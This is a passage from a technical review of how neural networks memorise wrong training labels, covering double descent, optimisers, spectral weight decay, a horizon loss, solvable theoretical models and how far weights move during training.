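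Some networks can't memorise all the wrong labels however long they train. Liu and Lu built a network for addition that used the same weights for the first and second number, which forces it to give the same answer to 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. Random errors usually give those two sums different labels, so the network could not fit all the labels at any size. When they made the errors agree for both orders, the network memorised every error once it was wide enough.

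The interpolation threshold is the size at which a network can just fit all its training labels. As networks grow towards it, their test error often rises, and beyond it the error falls again. Belkin and colleagues named this double descent in 2019. Kubo and colleagues recount that Nakkiran and colleagues then found it in many tasks and architectures, both as networks grow and as training goes on. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) reports that double descent in those results was strongest when the training set contained label noise, and that the peak in test error rose with the amount of noise.

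A rough explanation is that a network at the threshold has barely enough capacity to fit everything, so fitting the wrong labels distorts its outputs on other inputs. A much larger network can fit the same labels in many ways, and training tends to find one that does less harm elsewhere. Liu and Lu saw this pattern in modular arithmetic. Beyond the threshold, larger networks did at least as well on unseen sums, even though they had fitted every wrong label. With some types of unit, the improvement levelled off. Below the threshold, networks often gave the true answer to sums whose training label was wrong, because they couldn't fit all the labels. Solvable models help to explain why very large networks can sometimes do without early stopping.

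### Double descent during a single run

Test error can also fall, rise and fall again as a single network trains. Of the three networks Kubo and colleagues trained, only the largest showed this pattern. Its test loss rose between about epochs 100 and 7,000, while it was fitting the wrong labels, and then fell. The middle network's test loss never rose, and the smallest network's rose and did not recover. All three had fitted the wrong labels by the end, so fitting them is not enough to cause the second fall.

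In the experiments in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), removing the label noise makes the second fall disappear, so the wrong labels cause the whole pattern there. The study separates the network's output layer from the internal features that feed it. As test accuracy drops, the features get worse. The output layer also uses them poorly, since a new output layer trained on the same features does better. When test accuracy recovers, wrong labels dominate the updates to the output layer.

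*Forget Me Not* (2025) gives a different account of the recovery. Test accuracy drops when the network memorises wrong labels, but most of the examples it fits late in training are hard ones with correct labels. From these it learns patterns that also help on test images. One account is based on gradients and the other on numbers of examples, so both could be right. Either way, a second rise in test accuracy doesn't mean that the network has stopped fitting wrong labels.

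### Optimiser and learning rate

Whether a network fits the last few wrong labels depends on the optimiser and on how the learning rate changes. Baygorrea and Gomes trained their MNIST network in four ways, with 40 runs each at noise rates from 20% to 80%. They counted how many runs reached interpolation within 200 epochs, and measured how far test accuracy had fallen from its best by the end:

| Training method | Runs that reached interpolation | Average fall in test accuracy |
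|---|---|---|
| Adam, constant learning rate | 0% | 40.3 points |
| Adam with weight decay | 3% | 39.5 points |
| Adam, learning rate lowered along a cosine curve | 75% | 38.3 points |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 100% | 39.8 points |

The methods differed greatly in whether they memorised all the wrong labels, but hardly at all in how much test accuracy they lost. Once a network has memorised 96% of the wrong labels, memorising the last 4% does little further harm.

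Lowering the learning rate probably helps memorisation because smaller steps disturb the rest of the network less, so the network can fit the remaining exceptions. The jump in memorisation that Lin and Bradic saw straight after cutting the learning rate fits this explanation.

There is less evidence about whether a high learning rate prevents memorisation. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) studies a related problem, in which an easy cue such as the colour of a digit predicts the class for most examples but not all. With a learning rate of 0.001, networks kept relying on the cue and memorised the exceptions. With a rate of 0.1, they made confident mistakes on the exceptions, and the resulting large losses moved them away from the cue. This helped because the exceptions had correct labels and supported a better rule.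 Wrong labels don't support a better rule, so equally strong updates from them could do harm.

### Weight decay

Ordinary weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. A small amount had almost no effect in the MNIST runs above. In modular arithmetic, Liu and Lu found that stronger weight decay raised the size a network needs to fit all the labels, so a network of a given size might memorise fewer wrong labels.

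Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, changed how weight decay shrinks a weight matrix. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called its singular value. Ordinary weight decay shrinks all the strengths by the same percentage, while spectral weight decay subtracts the same amount from each.

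If a matrix has components of strength 10 and 0.5, ordinary decay of 1% leaves 9.9 and 0.495. Subtracting 0.1 from each instead leaves 9.9 and 0.4, so the strong component still loses 1% but the weak one loses 20%. Over many steps, repeated subtraction wears down the weak components unless the training data keep rebuilding them. The matrix then relies on fewer components, which means it has a lower effective rank.

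The optimiser first makes its usual update, giving a matrix Z with singular value decomposition UΣV<sup>T</sup>. The method then sets the new weights to Z − ηλUV<sup>T</sup>, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Calculating U and V exactly at every step would be slow, so Andriianov and colleagues used a faster approximation.

They expected this to limit memorisation because a network with fewer strong components has less room for individual exceptions. They tested it on 3,000 MNIST images with a network of four hidden layers, trained for 60 epochs without early stopping. The table gives the average accuracy on clean test images over five random choices of which labels to corrupt:

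| Noise rate | No weight decay | Ordinary | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 88.0% |
| 25% | 79.5% | 77.9% | 81.2% |
| 40% | 65.3% | 67.1% | 75.0% |
| 60% | 45.7% | 45.8% | 63.6% |

At 60% noise, spectral decay outperformed ordinary decay by 17.78 percentage points, and the network memorised fewer of the wrong labels. A second type of network, which processed each image row by row, gained 14.4 points.

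The gains were smaller when Andriianov and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify texts from four datasets. Both kinds of decay pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values instead of towards zero. Spectral decay did better than ordinary decay on every dataset and at every noise rate, by up to 4.59 points, but ordinary decay already gave most of the improvement. On a set of news articles with 60% noise, accuracy was 44.1% without decay, 78.4% with ordinary decay and 81.1% with spectral decay.

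Andriianov and colleagues assumed that no clean data was available for deciding when to stop training, but they used clean validation data to choose the strength of the decay. Someone with only noisy labels might choose a worse value. The MNIST training set was also one-twentieth of its usual size, and it is unclear whether the gain would be as large on the full dataset.

### Dropout, batch normalisation and data augmentation

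Dropout slows the fitting of random labels, as Arpit's team found, but does not reliably prevent it. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using the average and spread of the current batch, appears to speed up memorisation. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) compares five image networks with and without it, after corrupting 5% to 30% of the labels. At a learning rate of 0.001, the networks without it fitted the corrupted labels less well in 18 of 20 comparisons. The difference also appeared with other batch sizes and optimisers. The results give little evidence about the effect of batch size, because each comparison varies only the normalisation.

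Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of each image, such as cropped or flipped versions. It might slow memorisation, because the network would have to attach the wrong label to many versions of an image instead of one, but there is little direct evidence for this. The "benign memorisation" result described earlier shows that a network can still fit random labels perfectly when trained with augmentation.

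### The loss function

Cross-entropy pushes up the score of the given label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label. Once a network has learned the general pattern, it gives most wrong labels a low probability, so it is pushed towards them with a strength of nearly 1 every time they appear.

A loss that ignores labels with very low probability, in order to avoid learning wrong ones, can also discard correct ones, because a correct label that the network has not learned yet can have an equally low probability early in training. *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) tested such a loss on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 without added label errors. The loss equals cross-entropy when the label's probability, p, is above 0.1 and is zero otherwise. Before training, the network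 gave nearly all its probability to one class, whatever the image. Cross-entropy soon corrected this. With the new loss, the labels of images from the other nine classes had too little probability to affect training, and the network went on favouring the same class. With a gentler loss, which multiplies cross-entropy by a power of p, the network learned more slowly but did not get stuck.

Osband (2026), in *Planning to Learn*, solved this problem by changing the loss over time. His "horizon loss" starts out almost identical to cross-entropy and gradually stops pushing on labels that the network has no time left to learn. Let z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which rises as the network becomes more confident in the given label, and let H be an estimate of how much further z could rise before training ends. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), the push on each example becomes

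$$\sigma(z+H)\,(1-p).$$

The first factor is the probability that the network would give the label if it trained only on that example from then on. The second is the push from cross-entropy. Osband estimates the amount of remaining training, H, by summing the learning rates of the remaining steps and multiplying by a constant κ.

Suppose a network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.01. Cross-entropy pushes the network towards that label with a strength of 0.99. Under the horizon loss, the strength is 0.986 early on, when H is 10, but only 0.069 once H has fallen to 2. At that point, an example whose label has a probability of 0.4 still gets a push of 0.50, compared with 0.60 under cross-entropy, because the network could still learn it in time.

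Osband tested the horizon loss with symmetric label noise. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it improved test accuracy over cross-entropy by 3.3 points at 10% noise and by 7.3 points at 50%. On MNIST, the gain grew from 0.1 to 2.7 points as noise rose from 0 to 50%. Accuracy improved because the network gave less probability to wrong labels. On MNIST with 30% noise, this probability followed its value under cross-entropy for the first half of training, then dropped to about a third of that value by the end.

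Shrinking the horizon H during training is important. At H = 0, training maximises the probability of the given label. Training that way from the start reached an average probability of 4.2% on clean ImageNet test images, against 62% for cross-entropy, though on MNIST it beat cross-entropy when at least 20% of the labels were wrong. Other fixed values of H performed worse than the shrinking horizon in tests without label noise.

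The exact formula seems to matter less. Training with cross-entropy and switching to the H = 0 loss near the end did about as well on clean MNIST, and slightly better on clean ImageNet when the learning rate fell over time. The horizon loss had an advantage of only about 0.6 points on clean ImageNet with a falling learning rate, compared with 1.0 to 2.4 points at a constant rate. The noise experiments used a constant rate, so the gains with wrong labels might be smaller under the falling schedules most people use. Osband also chose κ using test accuracy, which may slightly inflate the results, although most values of κ gave some improvement.

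### Conditions compared

| Condition | Effect on memorising wrong labels | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Higher noise rate | Starts at about the same time but takes longer to finish | Good for random errors on small image datasets |
| Pair-flip instead of uniform noise | Little change in speed after correcting for chance | Limited: one network on MNIST |
| Full-batch training | Wrong labels can come before correct ones | Good for modular arithmetic, not established for images |
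| Larger network | Faster | Good: images and arithmetic |
| Falling learning rate, or stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam | More likely to fit every label, with little change in test accuracy | Limited: one network on MNIST |
| Ordinary weight decay | From almost none to a large reduction, depending on strength and task | Mixed |
| Spectral weight decay | Less memorisation, mainly at high noise rates | Moderate: one study of images and text |
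| Batch normalisation | More memorisation | Moderate: one study of five image networks |
| Data augmentation | Unclear | Weak |
| Ignoring unlikely labels from the start | Can stop the network learning correct labels too | Moderate: two studies, mostly without label noise |
| Horizon loss | Less memorisation late in training | Moderate: one study, tested with random errors at a constant learning rate |

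## What solvable models explain

When researchers deliberately mislabel some training examples, networks usually learn the correct labels first, but these experiments don't show why. To find out, theorists study models simple enough that they can calculate the whole course of training. Their conclusions are certain only for these simplified models, and how well they apply to real networks depends on how closely those networks meet the assumptions.

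### A linear classifier on two clouds of points

Early learning does not require a deep network. Liu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, also predicts the true classes first and memorises the wrong labels later.

The data form two clouds of points in d dimensions, one centred on a vector v of length 1 and the other on −v. The true label is +1 in the first cloud and −1 in the second. Each point is the sum of its cloud's centre, which all points in that cloud share, and its own random noise, which has standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The noise in any one coordinate is small, but over many dimensions it adds up to a length of about σ√d, much greater than the distance of 2 between the centres.

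The classifier has a weight vector θ and predicts +1 when θ·x is positive. Each example pushes θ in the direction yx, its input multiplied by its given label. For a correct label, yx is v plus noise, and for a wrong label it is −v plus noise. At the start of training all examples push about equally hard, so with a fraction p of the labels flipped the average push along v is

$$(1-p)\,v+p\,(-v)=(1-2p)\,v.$$

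The noise parts point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. With 20% of labels flipped, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the signal remains, so the first updates point in the same direction as with clean labels but are smaller. With 50% flipped, no signal remains.

The same averaging fits the MNIST results of Baygorrea and Gomes, where the average push still pointed towards the true class at 80% noise but pointed away from it when every label was wrong.

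As the classifier improves, correctly labelled examples push it less strongly and wrongly labelled ones push it more strongly. Let m be the probability that it gives an example's true class minus the probability that it gives the other class. On a scale where every example's push starts at about 1, a correctly labelled example pushes with strength 1 − m and a wrongly labelled one with strength 1 + m. If we ignore the noise, the pushes along v cancel when (1 − p)(1 − m) = p(1 + m), which gives m = 1 − 2p.

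With 20% of labels flipped, the pushes along v balance at m = 0.6. Each correct example then pushes with strength 0.4 and each wrong one with strength 1.6, so the wrong examples push four times as hard but are a quarter as numerous. The classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.8, the same as the share of correct labels. Moving further along v would not reduce the training loss, so later updates move θ along the noise of individual points, and the wrongly labelled points now have most of the influence.

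The theorem of Liu and colleagues quantifies this process from the start of training until θ·v reaches 0.1. Over that period, accuracy on the mislabelled points, judged against their true classes, rises from at most 50.01% to more than 99.99%. The average squared push from correctly labelled points starts near 1 and falls by at least 0.05, while that from wrongly labelled points rises by at least 0.05. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorises every wrong label.

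These statements hold with near certainty for very large datasets if σ is small enough and the number of dimensions lies between (1 − p)n and n, where n is the number of points. The lower limit guarantees that some flat boundary puts every point on the side of its given label. Liu and colleagues also saw the same two stages when they simulated 50 points in 100 dimensions with 40% of labels flipped, a case the theorem doesn't cover because there are more dimensions than points.

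In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise, the gradient's push towards or away from the true class was dominated by correct labels early in training and by wrong labels later, as in the linear model. This supports the model's account of the gradients, but a ResNet-34 also changes its internal features during training, which a linear classifier does not have.

### Fast and slow directions

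The two-cloud model has only one useful direction. Real data have many, and a model learns them at different speeds. The calculation is exact for a model with fixed features, trained on squared error in very small steps. Let y be the list of training labels and f(t) the list of predictions at time t. Let K be a matrix whose entries measure how much fitting one training example changes the prediction for another. Then

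$$\frac{df}{dt}=K\,(y-f).$$

An eigenvector of K is a pattern across the training examples, such as "positive for every cat, negative for every dog". Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, the gap between label and prediction shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, so it falls as e<sup>−st</sup>. Starting from predictions of zero, the model has learned a fraction 1 − e<sup>−st</sup> of that part of the labels by time t:

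| Eigenvalue | Learned at t = 1 | Learned at t = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 4 | 98% | 100% |
| s = 0.04 | 4% | 86% |

Eigenvalues tend to be large for patterns that many similar examples share, because fitting one of those examples also helps fit the others. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) compared true and random labels on the same inputs. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and gradient descent fitted them faster. The random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors, most of which had small eigenvalues. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) makes the same argument and demonstrates it by training a large model with fixed random features on images.

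This explains what happens to an individual wrong label. Suppose the labels are ±1 and 20% are flipped. Each given label can be split into 0.6 times the true label, which is the shared pattern, and a remainder. The remainder is 0.4 times the true label for a correct example and −1.6 times the true label for a wrong one. It averages zero over each class, so it belongs mostly to the slow directions. If the pattern has s = 4 and the remainder has s = 0.04, the model's score in favour of the true class of a mislabelled example is

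$$0.6\,(1-e^{-4t})-1.6\,(1-e^{-0.04t}).$$

At t = 1 this value is +0.53, and the model predicts the true class. It crosses zero near t = 12 and is −0.78 by t = 50, so the model predicts the wrong label.

### A guarantee for clustered data

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, turned this argument into a theorem about neural networks. It has four main assumptions:

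- The inputs fall into K clusters of roughly equal size. Every input lies within a small distance r of its cluster's centre, and all the inputs in a cluster have the same true class.
- Each class has a number between −1 and 1 as its label, and the numbers of different classes are at least δ apart.
- At most a fraction δ/8 of the labels in each cluster are wrong. The errors can follow any pattern.
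- The network has one hidden layer, whose width must grow with the number of clusters. Only the weights into that layer learn, by full-batch gradient descent on the squared error.

Under these conditions, after a limited number of updates, the network very probably predicts the true class for every input within r of a cluster centre, including every mislabelled training example. The required number of updates, like the required width, depends on the clusters and not on the number of examples. If the clusters are well separated, the required number of updates is at most of the order of K.

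The proof uses the network's Jacobian, a table showing how much each output changes with each weight. Its squared singular values are the eigenvalues s from the previous argument. Inputs in the same cluster are nearly identical, so their rows in the Jacobian are nearly identical too, and only about K singular values are large. The gap between true labels and predictions is nearly constant within a cluster, so it lies along the directions with large singular values, and training closes it quickly. The label errors vary within a cluster and lie mostly along the directions with small singular values.

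The exception is the average error in each cluster, which the network also learns quickly. Two labels differ by at most 2, so if a fraction δ/8 of a cluster's labels are wrong, the average error is at most δ/4. This is less than half the distance between two classes, so the class closest to the network's output is still the true one.

Li and colleagues also proved that fitting wrong labels moves the weights farther from their starting values. If two inputs are within r of each other but their labels differ by δ, the network has to turn a small difference in input into a large difference in output. The distance the weights must move then grows in proportion to δ/r. When the clusters are tight, the distance needed to fit only the true labels grows no faster than about √K. The section on what changes inside the network gives measured distances in real networks.

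Li and colleagues found support for the assumptions when they computed the Jacobian of a ResNet-20 with about 270,000 weights on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and automobiles. Only 10 to 20 singular values were more than a tenth as large as the biggest. The singular values were distributed similarly before and after training, which suggests that the fixed-feature approximation was reasonable in this case.

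The limit on errors is much stricter than experiments suggest it needs to be. With two classes labelled −1 and 1, δ is 2 and the theorem allows up to 25% wrong labels. With ten equally spaced classes, δ is 2/9 and it allows only 2.8%. In an MNIST experiment by the same team, a network trained with half of the labels corrupted and stopped early still gave the true class for nearly all training images. The theorem also helps little with human mistakes, because it limits the errors in each cluster separately, and annotators' errors concentrate on certain kinds of image.

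### A network that learns its own features

The spectral argument and the theorem of Li and colleagues treat the Jacobian as nearly constant, which is accurate only while the weights stay close to their initial values. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, object that this approach can't describe how practical networks learn new features. They analysed a two-layer convolutional network without assuming a nearly constant Jacobian.

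Each input in the model has two patches. One contains a fixed signal vector μ, with a plus or minus sign that gives the true class, and the other contains random noise. In a photograph of an aeroplane, the signal might be the wing and the noise the background. Labels are flipped at a fixed rate below 50%, which can differ between the two classes. The network trains by full-batch gradient descent on two-class cross-entropy.

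Han and colleagues write each of the network's filters as its starting value plus a multiple of μ and a multiple of every training example's noise patch. Call the average size of the signal part γ and that of example i's noise part ρ<sub>i</sub>. The score of the given label is then approximately

$$\gamma+\rho_i\ \text{ if the label is correct},\qquad \rho_i-\gamma\ \text{ if it is wrong}.$$

The learned signal and the memorised noise both help the network fit a correct label. The network can fit a wrong label only if it has memorised the example's noise more strongly than it has learned the signal.

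The analysis finds two stages:

1. Both parts grow, but γ stays ahead of every ρ<sub>i</sub>. At the end of this stage the network classifies every correctly labelled example as labelled and gives every wrongly labelled one its true class.
2. As the loss approaches zero, the gradient from wrongly labelled examples becomes relatively stronger, since the network already fits the others. It pushes γ down and the noise parts of those examples up. For a substantial share of them ρ<sub>i</sub> overtakes γ, and the network switches to the wrong label.

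For example, if γ is 1 and ρ<sub>i</sub> is 0.6, a wrong label scores −0.4 and the network predicts the true class. Once ρ<sub>i</sub> reaches 3, the wrong label scores +2. Without label noise, the network fits all the examples and its test error stays small.

The theorem also implies that final test error is at least half the lower of the two flipping rates, so at least 10% if 20% of labels are flipped in both classes. This bound depends on an unusual test set, in which each input contains the noise patch of a randomly chosen training example plus some fresh noise. Han and colleagues intend the reused patches to represent misleading features that recur in real data, such as backgrounds. When a test input repeats a patch memorised from a mislabelled example, the network predicts that example's wrong label. With completely fresh noise, memorised patches would matter much less, because random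 vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence about the order of learning than about how much memorisation harms accuracy on new inputs.

The proof also assumes that the number of dimensions is much larger than the square of the number of examples, and that the signal is neither too strong nor too weak relative to the noise. Han and colleagues simulated the model with 100 examples and only 2,000 dimensions, well below the square of 100 (10,000), and the two stages still appeared. A VGG network (an older type of image classifier) behaved similarly when trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 20% of labels flipped. Its accuracy on the mislabelled images, measured against their given labels, first dropped and then rose to 100%. Pixel-attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, highlighted wings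 and car outlines early in training and scattered parts of the background later.

The analysis covers only random errors and a two-layer network. The paper leaves open, for further work, whether the stages persist in deeper networks.

### When fitting every label does no harm

All these models suggest stopping training early. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found that early stopping can be unnecessary for large deep networks, and then built a model in which they could calculate when this is so.

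Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's main experiment used 7,000 CIFAR-10 images. The 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs kept their correct labels, while each of the 1,400 automobiles was labeled "cat" or "dog" at random. The networks had from about one to 100 trainable weights per image and were trained for 1,500 epochs on squared error. They measured errors on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs, and the share of automobiles whose random label the network had not yet fitted.

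Networks with a fixed first layer or only two layers behaved as the earlier theories predict. Their test error fell, then rose as they fitted the automobiles. Larger networks with four or more layers showed essentially no such rise. They did best on new cats and dogs after they had fitted all the random labels.

The result held with cross-entropy and data augmentation, with different optimisers and batch sizes, with 1,536 to 9,216 training images, and with up to 80% random labels. Test error still settled at very different levels across conditions, so random labels did harm, but stopping early did not reduce that harm.

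Automobiles never appear in the test set, so a network could fit their labels without disturbing the boundary between cats and dogs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on 1,400 additional cats and dogs. With cross-entropy and augmentation, test error again stayed near its lowest value. With squared error, the larger deep networks also reached their lowest test error after fitting every random label, but some of them then got visibly worse. About half of the random labels are correct by chance, so only about 10% of the labels in this version are wrong.

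### The phase diagram

The theory uses artificial data from the "rules-and-facts" model, which Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová introduced in 2026. Inputs are random points on a sphere in d dimensions, and a hidden direction divides the sphere into two halves. With probability 1 − ε, the half an input lies in determines its label, and otherwise the label is a coin flip. The trained model has to learn this rule and can fit the coin-flip labels only by memorizing them individually.

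The learner is a kernel method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, and it trains by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With many dimensions, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová show that the similarity matrix of a broad family of kernels simplifies to

$$K\approx\mu_1^2\,C+\mu_\star^2\,I.$$

C is the matrix of dot products between inputs, divided by d, and I is the identity matrix. The first term comes from the linear part of the kernel, which connects different examples and so can learn the rule. The second comes from the nonlinear part. Two different random inputs are almost perpendicular, so the nonlinear part adds almost nothing to their similarity, but it contributes fully when an input is compared with itself. This lets the model memorize each example's label separately.

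Only the ratio μ<sub>1</sub>/μ<sub>⋆</sub> affects the shape of the learning curves. Let b = (μ<sub>⋆</sub>/μ<sub>1</sub>)². Along an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue s, the model fits a fraction 1 − e<sup>−τ(s+b)</sup> of the training labels by rescaled time τ, as in the spectral argument above. Predictions on new inputs use only a share s/(s + b) of what the model has fitted, since the rest is in the private stores. For a slow direction with s = 0.1, that share is 50% if b = 0.1 but only 6% if b = 1.45. With b = 1.45, the model still eventually fits every training label, but much less of the noise in that direction affects its predictions on new inputs.

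Whether early stopping helps depends on how the ratio compares with a threshold:

$$c(\varepsilon)=\left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right]^{-1/2}.$$

| Kernel ratio μ<sub>1</sub>/μ<sub>⋆</sub> | Test error during training | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Above c ("rule-dominated") | Falls, then rises as the model fits the random labels | Helps |
| Equal to c ("optimal") | Falls until the model fits every label, and ends at the lowest value that any kernel in the family reaches at any time | Doesn't help |
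| Below c ("fact-dominated") | Falls until the model fits every label, but ends above the optimal kernel's error | Doesn't help |

The threshold is 1.03 with 10% random labels, 0.83 with 20% and 0.44 with 50%. It does not depend on the number of examples per dimension or on the size of the starting values. A linear rule can account for a share a² = 2(1 − ε)²/π of the variation in the labels, and c² equals a²/(1 − a²), the ratio of the variation a linear rule can predict to the variation it cannot. The best kernel therefore divides its strength between the linear part and the private stores in the same ratio.

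Whether early stopping helps a kernel with a fixed ratio can depend on the share of random labels. At a ratio of 0.73, training to the end is best with up to 26% random labels, and early stopping helps beyond that. The benefit is small in this example, at 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points for the values marked on the diagram.

For a rule-dominated kernel, the right penalty on the size of the solution reaches the same test error as the optimal kernel, although the model then no longer matches the training labels exactly. Early stopping always leaves a slightly higher error.

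Simulations with a standard nonlinear kernel matched the predicted curves on artificial data. On 3,072 CIFAR-10 images, again with randomly labelled automobiles, early stopping helped some kernels but hardly helped others. The kernels it hardly helped were not always the most accurate.

The threshold formula assumes that the hidden rule has no special relation to the directions in which the inputs vary most, and this assumption fits real images poorly. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová say that a rule aligned with selected directions could move the threshold. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* reports that true labels of real data tend to line up with the eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues. Different regimes may also exist for images, but the numerical threshold probably doesn't carry over.

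### Where theory and experiment disagree

The simple spectral model gets the effect of the noise rate wrong. With ten classes and the same two speeds as before (s = 4 and s = 0.04), it predicts that a mislabelled example switches to its wrong label at about t = 14 with 20% noise but at about t = 3 with 80%, because more noise weakens the shared signal. In the MNIST runs, memorisation started at about the same time at every noise rate and took longer to finish at higher ones. Those runs used cross-entropy and Adam, whereas the model assumes squared error and plain gradient descent. No experiment has established whether this explains the mismatch.

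In Liu and Lu's modular addition experiments, networks fitted wrong labels before correct ones. Liu and Lu attribute this to full-batch training, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the linear classifier of Liu and colleagues, the clustered-data theorem and the feature-learning model also use full-batch training, and in all three the correct labels are learned first. A more likely explanation is that the pattern in those three models is easy to pick up from the first update, while the rule of modular addition is slow to learn. The size of the starting values may also matter. In one of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's kernel simulations, large random starting values made the model learn the rule so late that it fitted the random labels before its test error had stopped improving.

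The largest disagreement is about what happens after a network has fitted the wrong labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová point out that the feature-learning analysis of Han and colleagues and a 2025 study of large two-layer networks by Montanari and Urbani both predict that fitting noisy labels eventually increases test error. Both analyses cover shallow networks, so they don't directly contradict the results for deep networks, but they can't explain those results.

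The experiments don't all agree either. Lin and Bradic's ResNet-18, which also learned to separate cats from dogs, got much worse on test images as it memorised the wrong labels. It trained on about twice as many wrong labels as the network in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's version with mislabelled cats and dogs, and for 100 epochs rather than 900 or more. Test error sometimes falls again late in training, as in the double descent described earlier, so the shorter run may have ended before a recovery. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the two set-ups side by side.

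The kernel result shows that fitting every random label can be the best policy, but Boncoraglio and Zdeborová say it does not explain their deep networks. A kernel's features are fixed in advance, and the favourable ratio has to be chosen by hand. They have not shown that deep networks arrive at a similar balance, and they leave open which aspects of feature learning, size and architecture would produce one. Their networks also hadn't reached the theory's end point, where the predictor matches every label exactly. After 1,500 epochs, the networks assigned every randomly labelled example its given label, but their squared error was still above zero.

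## What changes inside the network: weights, gradients and layers

The theories above predict that fitting wrong labels moves the weights farther than fitting correct ones, and in directions that learning the shared pattern barely uses. Researchers have checked both predictions in trained networks and have also looked for the layers where memorisation happens.

### How far the weights move

The distance from initialisation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights since the start of training. Computing it requires only the starting weights and one later checkpoint, so it can be done without knowing which labels are wrong.

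Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, trained networks with four hidden layers on MNIST. They stopped each run when at least 99% of the training images had a logit margin of at least 10, so all the runs fit their labels similarly well. The weights moved farther when more labels were wrong, and the effect was stronger with more training images. The same happened in a second experiment with two classes of digit and squared error.

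With correct labels, the distance the weights moved grew roughly as the number of training images to a power between 0.25 and 0.4, so ten times as many images moved the weights about 1.8 to 2.5 times as far. The width of the network had little effect, and the weights of wider networks sometimes moved less.

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) reports that, in VGG networks trained on parts of CIFAR-10, four measures of the size of the weights were all higher after training on random labels than on true ones. These measures give the distance of the weights from zero, not from their initial values, so they are weaker evidence of how far the weights moved during training. As Nagarajan and Kolter point out, the weights of a wide network are already far from zero before training starts.

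Both results agree with the theorem of Li and colleagues that fitting wrong labels requires the weights to move further. But Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *The Distance Between the Weights of the Neural Network Is Meaningful*, found that the weights moved less when more labels were shuffled. They shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels, in steps of 10 points, and trained a small convolutional network on each version for 10 epochs, always from the same starting weights. They concluded that wrong labels reduce the information a network takes in.

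### Equal training time or equal fit

Yang trained every network for about 3,900 updates, whatever the noise rate, while Nagarajan and Kolter trained each network until it fitted its labels.

Yang's network probably memorised few wrong labels in its ten epochs, since Zhang and colleagues found that networks are slow to start fitting random labels. Early in training, wrong labels cancel part of the gradient from correct ones, as in the two-cloud model, so a noisier dataset moves the weights less. The weight changes caused by memorisation come later.

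The fixed-feature model from the last section shows both effects. If a<sub>k</sub> is the size of the labels' component along eigenvector k, and s<sub>k</sub> is its eigenvalue, the distance D that the weights have moved by time t satisfies

$$D(t)^2=\sum_k \frac{a_k^2\,(1-e^{-s_k t})^2}{s_k}.$$

The predictions respond only weakly to the weights along slow directions, so the weights have to move a long way to fit that part of the labels. The division by s<sub>k</sub> reflects this.

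Take the earlier example, with labels of ±1, a fast direction (s = 4) for the shared pattern and a slow one (s = 0.04) for the errors. With correct labels, all of the squared label size (1 per example) is in the fast direction. With 20% of labels flipped, 0.36 is in the fast direction and 0.64 in the slow one. The relative distances are then:

| Time | All labels correct | 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
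| t = 1 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| t = 2.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| t = 50 | 0.50 | 3.5 |
| All labels fitted | 0.50 | 4.0 |

Early in training, the weights in the noisy run have moved a third less than those in the clean run, but by the end they have moved eight times as far. The same model therefore reproduces Yang's result if training stops early, and Nagarajan and Kolter's if it continues until the model fits the labels.

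Training time is therefore a good explanation for the disagreement, but not a proven one. The model assumes squared error and fixed features, and the two experiments also differed in network, data and loss function. Neither team ran a direct test, which would measure the distance at every epoch, at several noise rates, until every network fitted its labels.

### Whether distance measures information

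Yang and colleagues make a broader claim, that the distance between initial and final weights measures how much information a network has gained. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training narrows down the set of weights the network could have, and the information gained is the logarithm of how much this set shrinks.
2. All the weights that training can produce are equally likely, so only the size of the set matters.
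3. The smaller the set of possible final weights, the greater the average distance from a starting point to the nearest member of the set.
4. Each run ends at the member nearest to its start, so the distance it travels measures the shrinkage.

Yang and colleagues trained 1,000 networks and projected their weights into a few dimensions. The evidence for step 2 is a plot of this projection, in which the points spread evenly over a sphere. But independent random vectors with many dimensions have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular, so the plot would look like this even if some outcomes were much more likely than others.

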